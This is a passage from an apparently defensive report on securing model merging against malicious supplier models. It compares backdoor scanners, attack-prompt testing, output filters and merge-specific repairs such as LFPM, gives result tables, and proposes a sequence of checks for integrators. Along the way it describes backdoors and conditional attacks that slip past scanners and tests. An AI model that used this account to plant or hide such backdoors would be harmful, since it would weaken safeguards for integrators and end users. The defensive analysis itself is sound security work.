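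Backdoor scanners examine a model's outputs. BAIT, a recent scanner for language models, tries to reconstruct the attacker's target text from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. It reports a backdoor when a candidate text scores above 0.85, but RogueMerge's target text scored 0.38. GenLLMGuard searches for the trigger instead, but its top 20 guesses did not include the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues report no scanner results for a backdoor planted by plain fine-tuning in the same models, so it is hard to tell whether RogueMerge's backdoor is unusually well hidden or these scanners work poorly on such models in general.

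### Testing with attack prompts

A more direct check is for the integrator to attack the models with prompt injections, jailbreaks and extraction requests. The integrator tests each supplied model before merging and the merged model afterwards, and rejects any model on which these attacks succeed too often. For these three threats, the standard version of RogueMerge weakens the merged model against a whole class of prompts, whoever sends them. The integrator therefore measures the same success rate that the attacker hopes to exploit, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

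A small test would be enough to detect the jailbreaking attack. An integrator could send 20 prompts drawn from the same mix as the researchers' and reject the merge if nine or more succeed. A clean merge, with a success rate of 14.5%, would fail this test about once in 1,000 tries, while a malicious merge with RogueMerge's rate of 69.8% would pass about once in 200. Prompt injection is harder to detect because the rates are closer, at 33.7% for the clean merge and 49% for RogueMerge. An integrator would need roughly 160 prompts on each of two merges to detect that difference four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

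Real integrators would have a harder time detecting the attack. The researchers gave their tester the same prompts they had used to measure the attack, but an integrator has to choose prompts without knowing what the attacker trained for. Simple harmful requests can miss a weakness that elaborate ones expose.

Backdoors escape this check because the integrator's prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers also report that attack-prompt testing and the BAIT scanner both missed a conditional variant of the other three attacks. A good test result is therefore strong evidence that the standard attack is absent, but only weak evidence that a supplier who expected the test hasn't planted an attack that evades it.

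Zhang and colleagues did not test filters that check the inputs and outputs of a finished system. They argue that such filters address the jailbreak or the injection, not the malicious weights, and that attackers can adapt to them. But an operator could run WildGuard, the classifier the researchers used to score jailbreaks, on every output in the same way they did. Blocking everything it flagged would in principle have stopped every jailbreak they counted as successful. The filter would also block some harmless answers, and attackers could look for outputs that it misses, so its practical value is uncertain.

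Filters may help with backdoors too. Yuan and colleagues list input filtering among the established defences, and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* notes that several recent defences look for the recognisable signs that triggers leave in the input, such as particular words.

### Defences designed for merging

The methods above come from other areas of machine learning. Two defences designed for merged models have detailed results, both from image classifiers.

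Pawlak and colleagues propose that the integrator make a backdoor vector from a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtract a multiple of it from the merged model. This can weaken a backdoor that the integrator knows nothing about, because the vectors of different backdoors partly point in the same direction.

The researchers tested this on merges of ten models for the same task. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after they subtracted the vector with a coefficient of 0.5.

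| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| One BadMerging vector | 27.3% → 11.1% | 84.0% → 50.7% |
| Two vectors combined | 55.1% → 26.2% | 98.2% → 84.5% |
| Four vectors combined | 92.0% → 64.9% | 99.9% → 99.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. The defence helped against the standard attack, but had almost no effect on the group's own stronger attack on ImageNet100. For an attack that combines five vectors, the published results after subtraction are identical to those for four vectors, including the spread between runs. This looks like a copying error, so the table omits the five-vector results. The group calls its method a simple baseline for further work. It did not test an attacker who knew about the subtraction and tried to resist it.

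*From Parameters to Feature Space* presents the other defence, LFPM (Linear Feature Path Minimization), which adds a vector where Pawlak's group subtracts one. The integrator needs a set of ordinary labelled images, and the tests used 10,000 from ImageNet. The first step is to search for an overlay that disturbs the merged model much as a trigger would but leaves the features that describe each image's content alone. The integrator then trains a second model to classify the images correctly despite the overlay, and mixes its task vector into the merge:

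repaired weights = base weights + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × anti-backdoor vector

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the repair. The training has to work for the mixture, and LFPM saves effort by mixing the two models' features instead of their weights. This is an approximation. If D is the distance between the two models' weights and H is a limit on how sharply the features curve between them, the error is at most:

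α(1 − α) × H × D² / 2

The approximation is therefore least reliable for an equal mixture and for models that lie far apart.

The researchers compared LFPM with Pawlak's subtraction and with PAM, a general method that removes backdoors by fine-tuning a model towards a flat minimum. They merged six image models for different tasks, one of which contained a BadMerging backdoor. They repeated the test with an attacker who had trained the backdoor to withstand LFPM's main steps.

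| Defence | Standard attack: success | Standard attack: accuracy | Informed attacker: success | Informed attacker: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 99.96% | 62.7% |
| Subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 80.1% | 44.0% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 18.1% | 49.1% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 2.4% | 57.1% |

LFPM nearly eliminated the backdoor even when the attacker knew about the defence. That is better evidence than most defences have, but LFPM's designers chose the attack used in this test, and an outside team might find a stronger one. LFPM had no lead against LoBAM, which still succeeded 3.8% of the time with LFPM and 3.1% with PAM.

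Accuracy fell by an average of five points, but the losses were very uneven across tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, while three of the other four tasks lost less than half a point. The repair was trained on images from ImageNet, which are mostly everyday photographs, so it may have best preserved the skills those images exercised. To avoid such losses, an integrator would probably need clean images similar to those used in every merged task.

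Subtraction lowered accuracy by less than one point in its designers' tests and by more than 20 points here. The designers merged models that all did the same task, while this test merged models for six different tasks. The coefficients may also have differed. As with the attacks, each group reports its own method as the best, and the accuracy loss published for a defence may not hold for another kind of merge.

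Yang, Tang and colleagues proposed a third approach in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024). According to Pawlak and colleagues, it confines the merged weights to regions less susceptible to attack. The comparison in *From Parameters to Feature Space* does not include it. Pawlak and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Chen, Sun and colleagues that looks for conflicts between task vectors and uses them to neutralise backdoors in language models.

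Zhang and colleagues did not test RogueMerge against LFPM or against module switching, the merging-based defence that withstood an informed attacker. LFPM would need changes before such a test, because its overlay is designed for images and its training is designed for a fixed set of classes.

### An order of checks for integrators

No single check covers all four threats, so an integrator has to combine several. The table below starts with the check that takes the least effort, and its second column shows which steps are supported by published tests.

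| Step | Published tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check provenance | None against RogueMerge | A reputable supplier who cheats, or whose account an attacker has taken over |
| 2. Test each supplied model | Attack prompts expose the standard version of three of the four attacks | Backdoors, conditional attacks, and behaviour that appears only after merging |
| 3. Test the merged model | The same tests, applied after merging | Backdoors and conditional attacks |
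| 4. Repeat the merge with each model left out in turn | None against RogueMerge, although published clean merges suggest what to expect | Anything the test prompts don't trigger, and a weakness that two suppliers share |

Checking provenance means finding out who published a model, which base model and version it came from, and whether the supplier has a track record. It needs no computation and can rule out a model before anyone downloads it. Zhang and colleagues describe the origin of public models as largely unverified, but they did not test whether checking it would have stopped an attack. The integrator should also record the exact files and coefficients in the merge, so that anyone who later finds a fault can trace it to a supplier.

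An integrator testing a supplied model should compare it with an honest model for the same task as well as with the base model. On instruction following, this comparison would have exposed most of the LoBAM and Merge Hijacking models, but not RogueMerge's, which performed about as well as honest ones.

A model that passes those tests may still be unsafe to merge, because some attacks, such as the one in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, become active only in a merge. The integrator should therefore repeat the attack prompts on the merged model at the final coefficients, since changing them after the test could strengthen an attack that was too weak to notice.

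A high success rate at this stage is hard to interpret, because the integrator has no clean merge for comparison. The integrator can approximate one by repeating the merge with each model left out in turn. If exactly one supplier is malicious, one of these new merges contains no malicious model. In Zhang and colleagues' jailbreaking tests, the clean merge had a far lower success rate than the malicious one, so leaving out the malicious model should produce a large drop. Leaving out an honest specialist might even raise the rate, since the attack worked better in smaller merges. Their tests aren't an exact match for this method, because their clean merge replaced the malicious model with an honest one instead of leaving it out.

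For a fair comparison, the remaining models must keep their original coefficients. Otherwise, leaving one model out of a plain average of four would raise each remaining coefficient from 1/4 to 1/3, which could hide or mimic the effect of removing that model. Testing four supplied models this way would take only four more merges and, with 400 test prompts on each merge, 1,600 more answers to score.

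A large drop shows which model causes the weakness and justifies leaving it out, but does not prove that its supplier is malicious, because honest fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. If two suppliers have planted the same weakness, leaving out either model alone may change little, so the integrator would have to try leaving out pairs.

A backdoor with an unknown trigger could still get through all four steps. The integrator can reduce that risk with a size limit or a smaller coefficient, neither of which requires knowing the trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' defence tests, only the strictest size limit brought RogueMerge's backdoor down to 0%. An integrator who adopts a limit should measure how it affects the merged model's ordinary performance, because the published results don't report that effect for honest merges.
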